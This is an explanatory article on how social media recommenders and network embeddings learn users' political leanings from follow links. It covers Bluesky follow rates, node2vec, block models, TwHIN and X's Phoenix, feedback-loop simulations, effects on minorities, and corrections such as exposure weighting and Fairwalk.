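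Twitter's algorithm seems to have favoured the right before Musk renamed the platform. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), researchers calculated how often accounts of each leaning should appear in users' ranked feeds, given whom those users followed. Right-leaning accounts appeared more often than expected and left-leaning ones less often. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the algorithm promotes whatever draws the most engagement, and doubts that it has an ideology of its own. In the United States in 2023, he says, conservative content drew the most. If he is right, the same kind of algorithm could lead people to follow more left-leaning accounts in another country or on a platform with different users.

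### From a first interaction to a follow on Bluesky

Gauthier and colleagues compared follow lists, but did not observe how often contact with a new account led to a follow. Failla, Mesina and Rossetti (2026) measured this on Bluesky, where the default feed is chronological, in *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky*. They analysed 173 million likes, reposts, replies and quotes by 1.1 million users between February and September 2023. For each interaction, they checked how close the post's author was to the user in the follow network at that moment.

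| Author of the post | Share of interactions | Followed within 30 days of first contact |
|---|---|---|
| Already followed | 62.3% | does not apply |
| Not followed, but a followed account had shared the post | 12.2% | not reported |
| Not followed, but followed by one of the user's contacts | 18.3% | 11.9% |
| Further away | 7.2% | 3.3% |

The last two rows cover 22.3 million pairs of users and authors. Of these pairs, 8.4% led to a follow within 30 days, and over 90% of those follows came within a week. In 60% of the pairs, a contact of the user followed the author, and by these rates such pairs produced about 84% of the new follows.

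After Failla and colleagues adjusted for how active users were, how many accounts they followed and similar traits, the odds of a follow were still only about a third as high for distant authors as for nearby ones. Differences in the authors' popularity did not explain the gap either, but shared interests could still account for some of it.

The researchers could count only posts that users reacted to, and people scroll past most of what they see, so the 8.4% is not the chance that someone follows an account after seeing one of its posts. Some reactions may also be hostile. Pairs that began with a quote, which lets users add their own comment, had about 31% lower odds of leading to a follow than pairs that began with a like.

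Failla and colleagues did not measure politics, but the earlier example of two equal parties suggests how their rates could affect homophily. If 75% of follows are like-minded, so are 62.5% of contacts' contacts. Suppose that more distant accounts are evenly split. Then 57.5% of the authors in the last two rows would be like-minded, as would 60.5% of those users went on to follow, even if users ignored party. The lower rate for distant accounts therefore adds only about 3 points, far less than the preference for co-partisans in the follow-back experiments would add.

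These rates may not apply to a ranked feed. A feed like X's shows users the distant accounts it predicts they will engage with, so users might follow those accounts more often than the distant accounts they come across on Bluesky. The Bluesky data also end before the platform opened to the public. Comparable records from X would need to include every post a user saw from an unfamiliar account, whether or not the user reacted, and every later follow.

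## What embeddings learn from follow links

A recommender can suggest mostly co-partisans without storing anyone's party. Many recommenders represent each account by an embedding and train the embeddings to predict links, such as who follows whom. If most follows stay within a party, a model that predicts them well will tend to place members of the same party near each other. How clearly the parties separate depends on the share of links that stay within a party and the number of links each account has.

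### Finding two parties in a table of links

A simple model of a follow network has two equal parties and random links with no direction. Each account has d links on average, and a share h of them stay inside its party. The expected number of links between each pair of accounts is an entry in a table (a matrix) with one row and one column per account.

Multiplying the matrix by a list of numbers, one per account, replaces each account's number with the expected sum of its contacts' numbers. For some lists, called eigenvectors, this only multiplies every number by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. If every account starts with 1, every account ends up with d, so the first eigenvalue is d.

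Suppose instead that Democrats start with +1 and Republicans with −1. A Democrat has hd contacts with +1 and (1 − h)d contacts with −1, which add up to d(2h − 1). A Republican gets the same number with a minus sign. This list is the second eigenvector, and it separates the parties perfectly. Relative to the first eigenvalue, its eigenvalue is

2h − 1 = internal share of links − external share of links

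Among the political blogs of 2005, 91% of links were internal, which gives a ratio of 0.82. This ratio is the E-I index with its sign reversed and, in an evenly split population, also equals Coleman's index. A program can calculate the eigenvectors without party labels and use them to separate the two groups, but they don't show which group is Democratic.

A real network is a single random draw of links, and chance patterns in it can drown out the party division. Kojaku, Radicchi and colleagues (2023), in *Network community detection via neural embeddings*, give a threshold for this which, for two equal parties, amounts to

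average links per account × (2h − 1)² > 1

Below the threshold, no algorithm can assign accounts to parties better than guessing. The threshold is about 1.5 links per account at a ratio of 0.82, four at a ratio of 0.5 (75% of links internal), and 100 at a ratio of 0.1 (55% internal). The main connected part of the blog network has 1,222 blogs with about 27 links each, according to *Convexified Modularity Maximization for Degree-corrected Stochastic Block Models* (2015). That is about 18 times the 1.5-link threshold.

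Above the threshold, results are only guaranteed to be better than guessing. When Kojaku and colleagues simulated networks with five links per account, every method misclassified some accounts, because some had by chance more links with another group than with their own.

The strongest division in a network also does not have to be political. Suppose half of all accounts post in English and half in French, 99% of links stay within a language, and language is unrelated to party. The ratio for language is then 0.98, so the second eigenvector separates the languages and the third separates the parties. Party was the strongest division among the blogs partly because Adamic and Glance collected only American political blogs.

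### Why random walks place co-partisans together

DeepWalk and node2vec, two widely used methods for learning embeddings from links, adapt a technique for learning the meanings of words from the words around them. *Node Embedding via Word Embedding for Network Community Discovery* (2016) explains that accounts are treated as words and random paths through the network as sentences. To create each path, a program moves repeatedly from an account to one of its contacts at random, as in Twitter's first account recommender. It then trains each account's embedding to predict which other accounts appear within a few steps of it on these paths.

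In the network with 91% internal links, a walk that starts at a Democrat has a 91% chance of being at a Democrat after one step. After two steps, which lead to a contact's contact, the chance is 84%. In general,

chance of being in the starting party after t steps = (1 + 0.82ᵗ) / 2

This gives 69% after five steps and 57% after ten. Averaged over the first ten steps, co-partisans of the starting account appear about 39% more often than they would if party had no effect on the walks, and opponents appear about 39% less often.

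Kojaku and colleagues build on earlier proofs that node2vec, given enough dimensions, in effect approximates a matrix with one entry for each pair of accounts i and j:

log (average chance of being at j one to T steps after i / overall chance of being at j)

In the example, with T = 10, the entry is roughly log 1.39 = 0.33 for two co-partisans and log 0.61 = −0.50 for two opponents. The model approximates each entry by the dot product of two embeddings, which is found by multiplying them number by number and adding the results. It can make the dot product positive for co-partisans and negative for opponents by placing the parties on opposite sides of zero in some dimension.

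The researchers show that for long walks, the eigenvectors of this matrix match those of a rescaled link matrix, so node2vec can detect groups down to the theoretical threshold. The proof requires a fairly high average number of links per account. But in simulations with 100,000 accounts, node2vec also did well with only five links per account, where several standard spectral methods (which use eigenvectors directly) did much worse. *Community Detection Guarantees Using Embeddings Learned by Node2Vec* (2023) proves that clustering accounts by their node2vec embeddings recovers the groups in random networks of this kind as the networks grow.

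Kojaku and colleagues also tried the methods on the blogs without specifying how many groups to look for. DeepWalk and node2vec were among the methods whose clusters best matched the liberal and conservative labels.

### When popularity hides party

In real networks, unlike the simple example, some accounts have far more links than others. The average blog had 27 links, but the most connected one had 351. Karrer and Newman (2010), in *Stochastic blockmodels and community structure in networks*, show that ignoring these differences can hide the parties completely.

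They used a block model, which assumes that the chance of a link between two accounts depends only on their groups. The program tries different ways of dividing the accounts into groups and keeps the one that makes the observed links most probable. This means maximising the sum, over all pairs of groups r and s, of

m × log (m / (n_r × n_s))

Here m is the number of links between the two groups, and n_r and n_s are the numbers of accounts in each. The best division of the blogs into two groups separated well-connected blogs from poorly connected ones. This division's agreement with the political labels was 0.0001 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

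Karrer and Newman then replaced the number of accounts in each group with the group's total number of link ends. This corrects for degree, the number of links an account has. Agreement with the political labels rose to 0.72.

The correction matters because two popular blogs are likely to link to each other whatever their politics. The plain model can represent popularity only through its two groups, so it sorts blogs by popularity. The corrected model takes each blog's popularity as given and sorts blogs by the strongest remaining pattern, which was political.

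The division by popularity scored higher than the political one under the plain model, and the program arrived at it even when it started from the correct political labels, so a poor search for the best division does not explain the first result. In simulated networks where about 75% of links were within groups and accounts had either about 10 or about 30 links, the corrected model recovered most of the group structure and the plain model recovered none.

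The number of groups a model finds also depends on the correction. In an analysis cited by *Using Maximum Entry-Wise Deviation to Test the Goodness-of-Fit for Stochastic Block Models* (2017), the blogs divided into ten groups under the plain model and two under the corrected one. The paper's own test found the political labels compatible with the corrected model.

Kojaku and colleagues note that the main dimension of a DeepWalk embedding tends to reflect the number of links an account has, while node2vec's training largely removes this influence. On a platform where a few accounts have millions of followers, an embedding's main dimension may therefore represent fame, and a later dimension may represent party.

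### Placing users on a left-right scale

Political scientists use follow links to estimate where users sit on an ideological scale, as well as which group they belong to. *Measuring accuracy of network ideological embeddings with language models* (2020) traces the idea to NOMINATE, a method that places members of parliament on a scale based on how they vote on bills. For social media users, researchers replace votes with the politicians each user follows.

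The usual model is the one Pablo Barberá published in 2015. In the version that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) give in *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*,

chance that user i follows politician j = logistic(αᵢ + βⱼ − γ × distance²)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The term αᵢ is higher for users who follow many accounts, βⱼ is higher for popular politicians, and γ sets how quickly the chance of a follow falls with the political distance between user and politician. If αᵢ + βⱼ is −1 and γ is 1, the chance is 27% at distance 0, 12% at distance 1 and 0.7% at distance 2. Given only the follows, a program searches for the positions that make them most probable.

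The resulting scale has no labels, so researchers have to connect it to politics afterwards. *A political cartography of news sharing* (2025) built a map from the Twitter followers of 433 members of parliament. It rotated the map one degree at a time and compared each rotation with experts' ratings of the parties, to find the direction that best matched left and right.

The formula has no term for whether a user has come across a politician. If a politician is better known to everyone, β accounts for the difference. But if right-wing users come across right-wing politicians more often than left-wing users do, only the distance term can account for this.

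Suppose two equally popular politicians stand at −1 and +1 on the scale, and two users both prefer the one on the right by three to one. The first user comes across both politicians equally often, so the odds of following the one on the right are 3 to 1. The second comes across the one on the right three times as often, which raises the odds to 9 to 1. When follows are rare, the formula implies that

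user's position = log(odds) / 4γ

Since log 9 is twice log 3, the model places the second user twice as far from the centre, although the two users have identical preferences. Calibrating the scale with expert ratings of parties doesn't correct this, because it adjusts all users' positions in the same way.

The estimated positions can still be useful. *A political cartography of news sharing* cites research on French Twitter in which the positions closely matched how users described themselves. They measure which politicians a user follows, which usually reflects the user's politics. They are less suitable for studying how much those follows result from preference rather than exposure, because the model attributes the effects of both to ideology.

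### From Twitter's embeddings to X's transformer

Twitter used embeddings like these in its recommenders. The blog post *X just open sourced its algorithm* lists two of them, SimClusters and TwHIN, among the components of the system Twitter made public in 2023.

SimClusters grouped well-known accounts into communities by how much their followers overlapped, then described each user by the communities of the accounts they followed. Two senators from the same party share many followers, so they would tend to fall into the same community. A user who followed either senator would score highly for that community.

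TwHIN placed users, posts and advertisements in one space and trained on several kinds of links, such as follows and likes. As Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe it, each kind of link had an embedding of its own, and the score for a possible link was

(user's embedding + embedding for "follow") · target account's embedding

The dot stands for the dot product. Training raised the scores of existing links and lowered those of randomly chosen pairs with no link. If two users followed many of the same accounts, training pulled both users' embeddings towards those of the accounts, and so towards each other. An account that one of them followed would then also score highly for the other.

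According to Social Media Today, X did not update the code it published in 2023 until it released a new version in January 2026. X's description of the "For You" feed, updated in May (X, 2026), includes neither SimClusters nor TwHIN. A system called Phoenix replaces them. To find posts from accounts a user does not follow, one part of Phoenix turns the user's features and past engagement into an embedding, and another part turns posts into embeddings. Phoenix then retrieves the posts whose embeddings have the highest dot products with the user's. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, predicts how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on a retrieved post, such as liking it, replying to it or blocking its author.

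In this design, the accounts a user follows still supply one of the two pools of posts, and the system also takes in data on mutual follows and starter packs. One of the 15 predicted actions is following the post's author, so the feed favours posts predicted to lead to new follows.

Engagement history probably also reveals party, because people's likes and shares reflected their politics in the experiment by Barrie and colleagues. X has released a small pre-trained version of Phoenix with 256-dimensional embeddings, which researchers could search for a left-right dimension.

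### Political dimensions in recommenders

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti searched for such a dimension in the system that preceded Phoenix. Between January 2023 and May 2024, 682 volunteers in France used a browser extension that recorded 2.5 million "Who to Follow" suggestions. The researchers had no access to X's embedding, so they approximated it. Using TwHIN's published scoring formula, they looked for the 256-dimensional embeddings of 26,509 accounts that best explained both the suggestions and who followed whom.

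They tested the reconstruction on suggestions they had held back. They paired each suggested account with a contact of one of the user's contacts that X had not suggested. The model scored the suggested account higher 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Simple rules, such as picking whichever account more of the user's contacts followed, did worse than chance. The reconstruction therefore captures part of how X chose accounts, but far from all of it.

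The researchers then looked for the direction in the embedding that best matched each of several traits. Users' positions along the left-right direction had a correlation of 0.89 with their estimated political leanings, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was 0.86 for hostility to elites, 0.85 for interest in news, 0.73 for popularity, 0.56 for age and 0.38 for gender. The left-right direction was largely separate from the age and gender directions, so it did not merely reflect young people or women leaning left.

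With 256 dimensions, some direction will correlate somewhat even with random labels. For the 8,249 accounts with an estimated leaning, the correlation expected by chance is about 0.18, far below the observed 0.89.

A greater concern is circularity. The estimated leanings came from a Barberá-type model of which politicians people followed, and the researchers also used follows to reconstruct the embedding. The two measures could therefore share errors, such as placing users too far from the centre because of which accounts they had come across.

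*How do recommender systems learn political opinions?* largely avoids this overlap. Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti estimated users' leanings from follows in the same way, but trained a recommender on the websites that nearly 40,000 French Twitter users had linked to. They used matrix factorisation, a common method that gives each user and each website a short list of numbers, then adjusts the numbers until the dot product of a user's list and a website's list matches how often that user shared that site. They gave the model no information about politics. In a test, 35% of its top ten suggestions were correct, against about 0.01% for random guesses.

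Two of the model's 12 dimensions turned out to represent politics, one for the left and one for the right. The method does not allow negative numbers, which may be why it did not put both sides on one scale. Users' average position shifted with their political leaning by 0.94 standard deviations on one of these dimensions and 0.59 on the other. The shift with age or gender did not exceed 0.16 standard deviations on any dimension.

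The websites provided a further check, because other researchers had already classified French news outlets by their links to one another. Left-wing outlets scored 1.77 standard deviations above average on one of the two dimensions, and outlets of the nationalist "identitarian" right scored 1.18 above average on the other. This is good evidence that a recommender can learn political leaning from ordinary behaviour. However, the model was much simpler than X's, and all the users followed several politicians, so their sharing is probably more political than most people's.

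YouTube offers similar evidence. *Tube2Vec* (2023) compared embeddings of channels based on their content, on how people shared them and on YouTube's recommendations. The embedding based on recommendations matched existing labels of the channels' politics best.

### Inferring the politics of people who never state them

Homophily makes it possible to infer a user's party from their contacts, even if the user has never posted about politics or followed a politician. In an evenly split network where 91% of links are internal, guessing that a user shares the party of one contact is right 91% of the time. Using the majority party among three contacts raises the accuracy to 98%. If 75% of links are internal, three contacts give 84%.

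These figures are based on the assumption that each contact provides independent evidence. Three contacts from the same family or workplace provide less information than three unrelated ones. The figures are also averages, and users who follow both sides are harder to classify than the rest.

Even with a correlation of 0.89, predictions of individual users' leanings from their positions in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's embedding would typically be off by nearly half a standard deviation. The labelled users had also all followed at least three members of parliament, so accuracy could be much lower for people who follow no politicians.

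European data protection law generally forbids processing data that reveal political opinions without explicit consent, and Brazil, South Korea and Switzerland have similar rules. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that these rules are hard to apply to embeddings. If an embedding that incidentally encodes political leaning counts as such processing, many ordinary recommenders might be illegal. If it does not, a platform could find the left-right direction and use it to target political advertising without recording anyone's party. Their study shows that political leaning can be read from the embeddings, but not that X has used it to label people.

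### When averaging over contacts fails

Graph neural networks can use an account's own data, such as its posts, as well as its links. In the basic design, each layer averages an account's features with those of its contacts and then applies learned weights. With two layers, an account's embedding also depends on the features of its contacts' contacts.

This works well when contacts are alike. Suppose a program can tell a user's party from their posts with 70% accuracy. If it instead classifies 11 of the user's contacts by their posts and takes the majority, its accuracy depends on the internal share of links:

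| Internal share of links | Accuracy from the user's own posts | Accuracy from the majority of 11 contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 70% | 87% |
| 75% | 70% | 75% |
| 60% | 70% | 61% |
| 50% | 70% | 50% |

The contacts help because errors about individual contacts partly cancel out when averaged. But each contact is less informative about the user when more links cross party lines, and when fewer than about 69% of links are within a party, the user's own posts are the better guide. Adding layers makes this worse, because each layer averages over contacts again. Each round of averaging multiplies the average difference between the parties by 2h − 1, where h is the share of links within a party. Two rounds leave 67% of the difference when h is 91%, but only 4% when h is 60%.

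Contacts are least informative about a user's party when about 50% of links are internal. If only 10% were internal, most contacts would belong to the other party, and a trained network could learn to predict the opposite of the majority's party. The type of link therefore matters. Averaging over the leading bloggers' citations of one another would reveal a lot about a blogger's party, but averaging over their mentions of the 2004 presidential candidates would reveal little. A model that keeps the user's own features separate from the average over contacts can rely on those features when the contacts are uninformative.

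A high average accuracy can also hide failures for a minority. In the earlier Bluesky example, 91% of users leaned left, and only 16% of the accounts that right-leaning users followed were also right-leaning. A program that gave each user the leaning of most accounts they follow would mislabel nearly all right-leaning users, yet still be right for roughly 91% of users overall. It could do better by learning that 84% is a low share of left-leaning follows for Bluesky. But if users follow 20 accounts each, typical left-leaning and right-leaning users differ by only about two of those accounts, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

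## What happens when recommenders are trained on these links

A recommender trained on past follows affects which accounts users come across. Users follow some of these accounts, and the platform adds the new follows to the data for the next round of training.

Suppose a user meets members of both parties equally often but is three times as likely to follow a co-partisan, so that 75% of the user's follows are co-partisan. A recommender that copies this mix will make 75% of its suggestions co-partisan. If the user chooses among the suggestions with the same three-to-one preference, 90% of the new follows will be co-partisan, because the preference counts twice, once through the training data and once through the user's own choice. If the platform then retrained the model only on the new follows, the next batch of follows would be 96% co-partisan.

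Old follows slow this down. If the user starts with 100 follows and adds 100 each round, the overall share rises from 75% to 82.5% and then to 86%. If the user stopped caring about party after the first 100 follows, the share would stay at 75%, because the model would keep copying a preference the user no longer had.

*Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (2012) proves a similar result for a simplified version of SALSA, the method behind Twitter's early suggestions. In its model, users choose red or blue books. The algorithm favours the colour a user already prefers, but its suggestions are no more one-sided than the user's past choices. The suggestions make the user's choices more one-sided if and only if the user is biased, meaning that the probability of accepting a book equals its colour's current share of the user's choices. Suppose 75% of a user's books are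 red, and so are 60% of the suggestions. If the user accepts both colours equally readily, 60% of the new books will be red, which brings the collection closer to balance. If the user is biased, 82% of the new books will be red.

The feedback loop matters more where recommendations produce a larger share of follows. At Twitter, they once accounted for more than one in eight new connections. *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of over half for some social networks.

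### Testing a recommender on hidden follows

Engineers often test a recommender by hiding some of the links in a network, training the model on the rest, and counting how many of its suggestions match the hidden links. This rewards a model for reproducing past exposure.

Suppose a platform has 100 co-partisans and 100 counter-partisans of a user. The user has met 90 of the co-partisans and followed 9, and has met 10 of the counter-partisans and followed 0.5 on average. If engineers hide these follows and test whether random suggestions match them, a suggested co-partisan has a 9% chance of matching and a suggested counter-partisan has a 0.5% chance, which is 18 times lower. But the user follows 10% of the co-partisans they meet and 5% of the counter-partisans, so if the platform showed the suggestions, the user would follow suggested co-partisans only twice as often.

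The test is flawed because it counts every missing link as a failure. Of the 99.5 counter-partisans the user does not follow, they have seen and passed over 9.5 and have never seen the other 90. Training can introduce the same error. TwHIN's training, for example, lowered the scores of unlinked pairs whether or not the user had ever seen the account.

Sanz-Cruzado and Castells (2018), in *Enhancing Structural Diversity in Social Networks by Recommending Weak Ties*, ran this kind of test on about 10,000 Twitter users. They trained eight methods on three weeks of replies, mentions and retweets, and tested them on new contacts in the following week. Only about 6% of the best method's top ten suggestions matched a new contact. The test doesn't measure how many of the rest the users would have liked.

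A recommender can also become more accurate because its suggestions have changed the user's profile. In *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, Tang, Huang and Sang (2025) simulated users rating suggested products and updated each user's profile after every round. Over time, the suggestions matched the profiles better but covered fewer categories. Part of the improvement came from profiles moving towards earlier suggestions.

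Showing suggestions to real users avoids some of these problems, because the platform can observe which ones they turn down. But if an experiment gives suggestions to only half of the users, those users' new ties also change whom the other half meet. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, such experiments overestimated one recommender's effect on homophily and underestimated another's, even after a correction for this.

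### Simulations of suggestions based on shared contacts

Simulations can compare the same network with and without a recommender, which is almost impossible on a real platform. In *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021) simulated users whose opinions and ties changed together. Suggesting accounts that shared many contacts with the user created tight communities, which made it easier for opinions to polarise even though nobody chose contacts by opinion. In a version where some users moved away from opposing views instead of towards them, suggesting accounts with few shared contacts led to more moderate opinions.

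Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, extend this model. Apart from a little noise, their rule for suggestions based on shared contacts is

chance of suggesting account j ∝ (contacts shared with j)^η

With η = 1, an account with ten shared contacts is ten times as likely to appear as an account with one. With η = 3, it is a thousand times as likely. A second rule favours accounts with similar opinions, and the researchers varied the weight of each rule. Users accept every suggestion and drop one of their old ties at random. Their opinions then change as follows:

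new opinion = 0.99 × old opinion + 0.1 × average of tanh(0.3 × contact's opinion)

The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, which limits the influence of contacts with extreme opinions. If everyone in a group agrees and hears only from the group, this formula takes their opinion to about 10 or −10. A network that stays well connected therefore ends up with one shared extreme opinion, while a network that splits can end up with groups at opposite extremes. The recommender affects whether isolated groups form.

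Recommending users with similar opinions and recommending users with shared contacts both split the network when the rule was strong enough. The similar-opinion rule split it at lower strengths, into two groups of about equal size. The shared-contact rule, when strong, produced one large group and many small opposing ones.

Opinions were most moderate when the recommender combined a strong rule for similarity of opinion, which had 50 to 75% of the weight, with a weak rule for shared contacts (η below 0.4). The two sides then remained linked. At η = 0.4, an account with ten shared contacts is only 2.5 times as likely to be recommended as an account with one. This is compatible with the finding by Santos and colleagues, because a strong preference for shared contacts closes communities off, while a weak one still lets through many accounts from outside.

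### When the starting network matters

In *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2021) tested several existing recommendation algorithms, including SALSA, on simulated networks of 400 accounts with about 5,500 follows. They varied how often members of a community shared its opinion and how separate the communities were, and ran 500 simulations for each setting. In one version, two users who interacted moved closer in opinion if they started within 0.2 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, users exchanged evidence about a factual question.

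The researchers measured echo chambers by the correlation between each user's opinion and the average opinion of the accounts they followed. Every algorithm raised this correlation when more than half of the users shared their community's opinion and the communities still had many links between them. Most algorithms had little effect when few users shared their community's opinion. Some even mixed communities that were already separate.

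The effect was small unless users also dropped accounts they disagreed with. The table gives the change in the correlation for personalised PageRank, which suggests accounts that random walks from the user often reach. It uses the version in which users with similar opinions move closer together:

| Starting network | User drops a random follow | User tends to drop follows with distant opinions |
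|---|---|---|
| Few share their community's opinion, communities mixed | −0.03 | +0.64 |
| Few share it, communities separate | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| Most share it, communities mixed | +0.08 | +0.76 |
| Most share it, communities separate | 0.00 | +0.08 |

The comparison networks had no recommender and kept all their original follows. The right-hand column therefore shows the combined effect of suggestions and selective unfollowing, and unfollowing seems to account for most of that effect.

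The condition about the starting network also depends on the measure. Cinus and colleagues' second measure was how rarely random walks cross from one side of the opinion scale to the other. With random unfollowing, personalised PageRank raised this measure by 0.13 in both mixed networks, whether or not most users shared their community's opinion. A recommender can therefore separate the two halves of a network without making users' immediate contacts more alike.

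### Effects that outlast the recommender

Zhang and colleagues simulated a growing network that started with two groups of 50 people. Newcomers first met strangers and then some of those strangers' contacts. About 75% of the initial ties were within a group, by their definition of homophily. For a limited period, everyone also received suggestions and accepted half of them regardless of group.

Suggesting contacts of contacts lowered homophily, as one would expect if users accept such suggestions without regard to group. Suggesting people with similar embeddings raised it. Both effects faded slowly after the suggestions stopped, because newcomers kept meeting people through ties the recommender had created. The network returned towards its natural course faster when newcomers were barred from using those ties.

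Some effects reversed over time. Suggesting contacts of contacts made the number of ties per person more equal while the feature was running, but less equal after it stopped. People who had received suggestions kept their extra ties, while newcomers got none, so the well-connected became a shrinking minority. A platform that measured inequality only while the feature was running would have concluded that the feature reduced it.

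In *Segregation Before Polarization*, Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) compared recommendations based on opinions with recommendations based on shared contacts in a network of 500 accounts. Each account followed 15 others and saw ten recommended posts per round. When users changed their follows, they dropped someone they disagreed with and followed the author of a recommended post they agreed with.

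When users changed their opinions and their follows at similar rates, opinion-based suggestions tended to divide the network before opinions diverged. When the network divided first, users nearly always reached a consensus eventually if there was no reposting, but many networks stayed polarised if there was. Zhao and colleagues suggest that platforms change their recommendations as a debate develops, and rely more on shared contacts once communities have begun to harden.

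The simulation provides little evidence that recommenders cause segregation, because its users always replace accounts they disagree with with ones they agree with. Even when the suggestions were random, networks could divide before opinions did. The simulation can compare how different suggestions change the speed and order of a process that users' behaviour already drives.

### Which assumptions fit real platforms

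Real recommenders do use shared contacts, as Instagram's description and Twitter's early design confirm, but the simulations model users' behaviour less realistically. Dantas Franco and colleagues assume that users accept every suggestion, and Zhang and colleagues' main simulations assume that group membership does not affect acceptance. In the follow-back experiments, however, politically active users clearly preferred co-partisans.

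The assumption that every new tie replaces an old one is also doubtful. Researchers defend it because people can pay attention to only a few contacts, but Bluesky users kept nearly all the follows they gained from starter packs in 2024, so follow lists change much more slowly than in most of these models. The experiments on blocking give some support to selective removal, but they involved strangers who had just followed the user, not accounts the user had chosen to follow.

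The simulations' weakest assumption is that contacts readily change each other's opinions. Reducing like-minded content on Facebook for three months had no measurable effect on attitudes, and X's algorithm had a small effect. Mäs and Bischofberger, cited in *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions*, found that whether personalisation polarises people depends largely on the model's assumptions about how opinions change. The simulations are therefore more useful for studying who becomes linked to whom than for predicting political attitudes.

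Evidence from working platforms is mixed, and little of it concerns politics. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment on IBM's internal social network in which several recommenders reduced homophily between groups. They also cite a study of Flickr and Tumblr in which recommended links were more diverse than links users formed on their own. In the Twitter audit, accounts that accepted every suggestion did not end up in one-party networks. None of these studies followed a political network through repeated retraining. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommenders and polarisation, finds direct evidence for effects on exposure, but only indirect and inconsistent evidence for the full feedback loop.

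### How a minority loses visibility

Recommenders that favour well-connected accounts can put a small group at a disadvantage without using group labels. Suppose a majority makes up 80% of a population and a minority 20%. Everyone meets others at random and follows the same number of accounts. The minority's share of all follows then depends on who prefers their own group:

| Who prefers their own group by three to one | Minority's share of all follows |
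|---|---|
| Nobody | 20% |
| Both groups | 15% |
| Only the majority | 10% |
| Only the minority | 25% |

When both groups prefer their own members equally strongly, the average minority member gets 31% fewer followers than the average majority member. Most potential followers belong to the majority, so the minority loses more follows to the majority's preference than it gains from its own. If a recommender then suggests accounts in proportion to their follower counts, and everyone applies the same preference when picking a new set of follows from the suggestions, the minority's share falls from 15% to 11%. A list that shows only the top accounts could widen the gap further, because accounts just below the cut-off are never suggested.

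*Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks* (Karimi et al., 2018) shows that how a minority ranks by number of ties depends on both group size and homophily. Fabbri and colleagues (2020) studied account recommenders directly. According to Cinus and colleagues' summary of their results, recommenders gave disproportionate visibility to a minority when it was homophilous and to the majority when the minority was not. The last two rows of the table show the same contrast.

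Repeated suggestions can compound these differences. In *Link recommendations*, Ferrara and colleagues (2022) repeatedly applied five algorithms to artificial networks. According to Zhang and colleagues, such studies find that popular accounts become more popular and homophily increases over time.

Which group gains visibility also depends on the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues simulated a network with a 40% minority whose members tended to connect with each other and a majority whose members mostly had ties to the minority. Embedding-based suggestions favoured the minority, while suggesting contacts of contacts gave more visibility to the majority. Majority members were already connected to many of the minority members within two steps of them, so the remaining candidates were more often from the majority.

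In a political network, the disadvantaged group could be the supporters of a small party or, on Bluesky, conservatives. If 9% of users lean right and everyone has a three-to-one preference for following their own side, right-leaning users will receive only 5% of follows. A recommender trained on those follows would start with data that under-represents right-leaning users, even though no engineer intended it.

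### Weighting follows by exposure

One correction is to give more weight to follows of accounts that the user was unlikely to meet. Statisticians call this inverse-propensity weighting:

weight of a follow = 1 / chance that the user met the account

In the example with 100 accounts on each side, the user met 90% of co-partisans and 10% of counter-partisans. Dividing the follows by these rates gives 9 / 0.9 = 10 co-partisan follows and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 counter-partisan follows. The user would have followed these numbers of accounts after meeting everyone, for a co-partisan share of 67%. Engineers can weight hidden follows the same way when they test a model.

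The method needs accurate estimates of each user's chances of exposure. A platform knows which accounts it has suggested, but not which ones users have heard about from friends or on television. If it wrongly believed that the user had come across 80% of co-partisans and 20% of counter-partisans, the weighted follows would be 11.25 and 2.5, and the estimated share would be 82%. If users never come across some kinds of accounts, the platform can't use weights to learn whether they would like them. It would have to show them a few such accounts at random.

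The weights also make estimates for individual users unstable. A user with nine co-partisan follows and no counter-partisan ones would have an estimated co-partisan share of 100%, but a single counter-partisan follow would lower it to 50%. Averaging over many similar users makes the estimates more stable but less personalised.

Even if a platform estimates a user's preference for co-partisans perfectly, matching its suggestions to that preference counts it twice. A user who is twice as likely to follow a co-partisan would choose 67% co-partisans under equal exposure. If 67% of the suggestions are already co-partisan, the share among the user's new follows rises to 80%. To keep it at 67%, the platform has to suggest both parties equally and leave the selection to the user.

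### Taking party out of the embedding

Fairwalk, a fairness-aware method that Rahman and colleagues introduced in 2019, changes the random walks from which node2vec learns its embeddings. At each step, it picks one of the groups among an account's contacts with equal probability, then picks a contact from that group. In an evenly split network where 91% of links are within a party, an ordinary step stays within the party 91% of the time. If the groups are parties, a Fairwalk step does so only 50% of the time. Co-partisans and opponents then appear equally often on the walks, which removes the main cause of their separation in the embedding.

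This gives a few contacts a lot of influence. If an account has 91 co-partisan contacts and 9 counter-partisan ones, a walk will visit each counter-partisan about ten times as often as each co-partisan. Those nine may be unusual members of their party, such as journalists or people who enjoy arguing. The method cannot help an account with no counter-partisan contacts, since the walk has none to visit. It also needs a party label for each account, which could conflict with data protection law.

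Another approach is to train the embedding as usual and then delete its left-right direction. If v is that direction, with length 1, and e is an account's embedding, the new embedding is

e − (e · v)v

The result contains no information along v, but a model can still infer party from other patterns. Suppose young city dwellers and older rural people support one party, while older city dwellers and young rural people support the other. Neither age nor place alone predicts party, so removing a single left-right direction would not help, but the two together identify everyone's party. Real differences are less tidy, but a flexible model can find such combinations in hundreds of dimensions. Party can also affect recommendations through another part of the recommender, such as a ranking by shared contacts, or return to the embedding when the platform retrains it on follows that are still homophilous.

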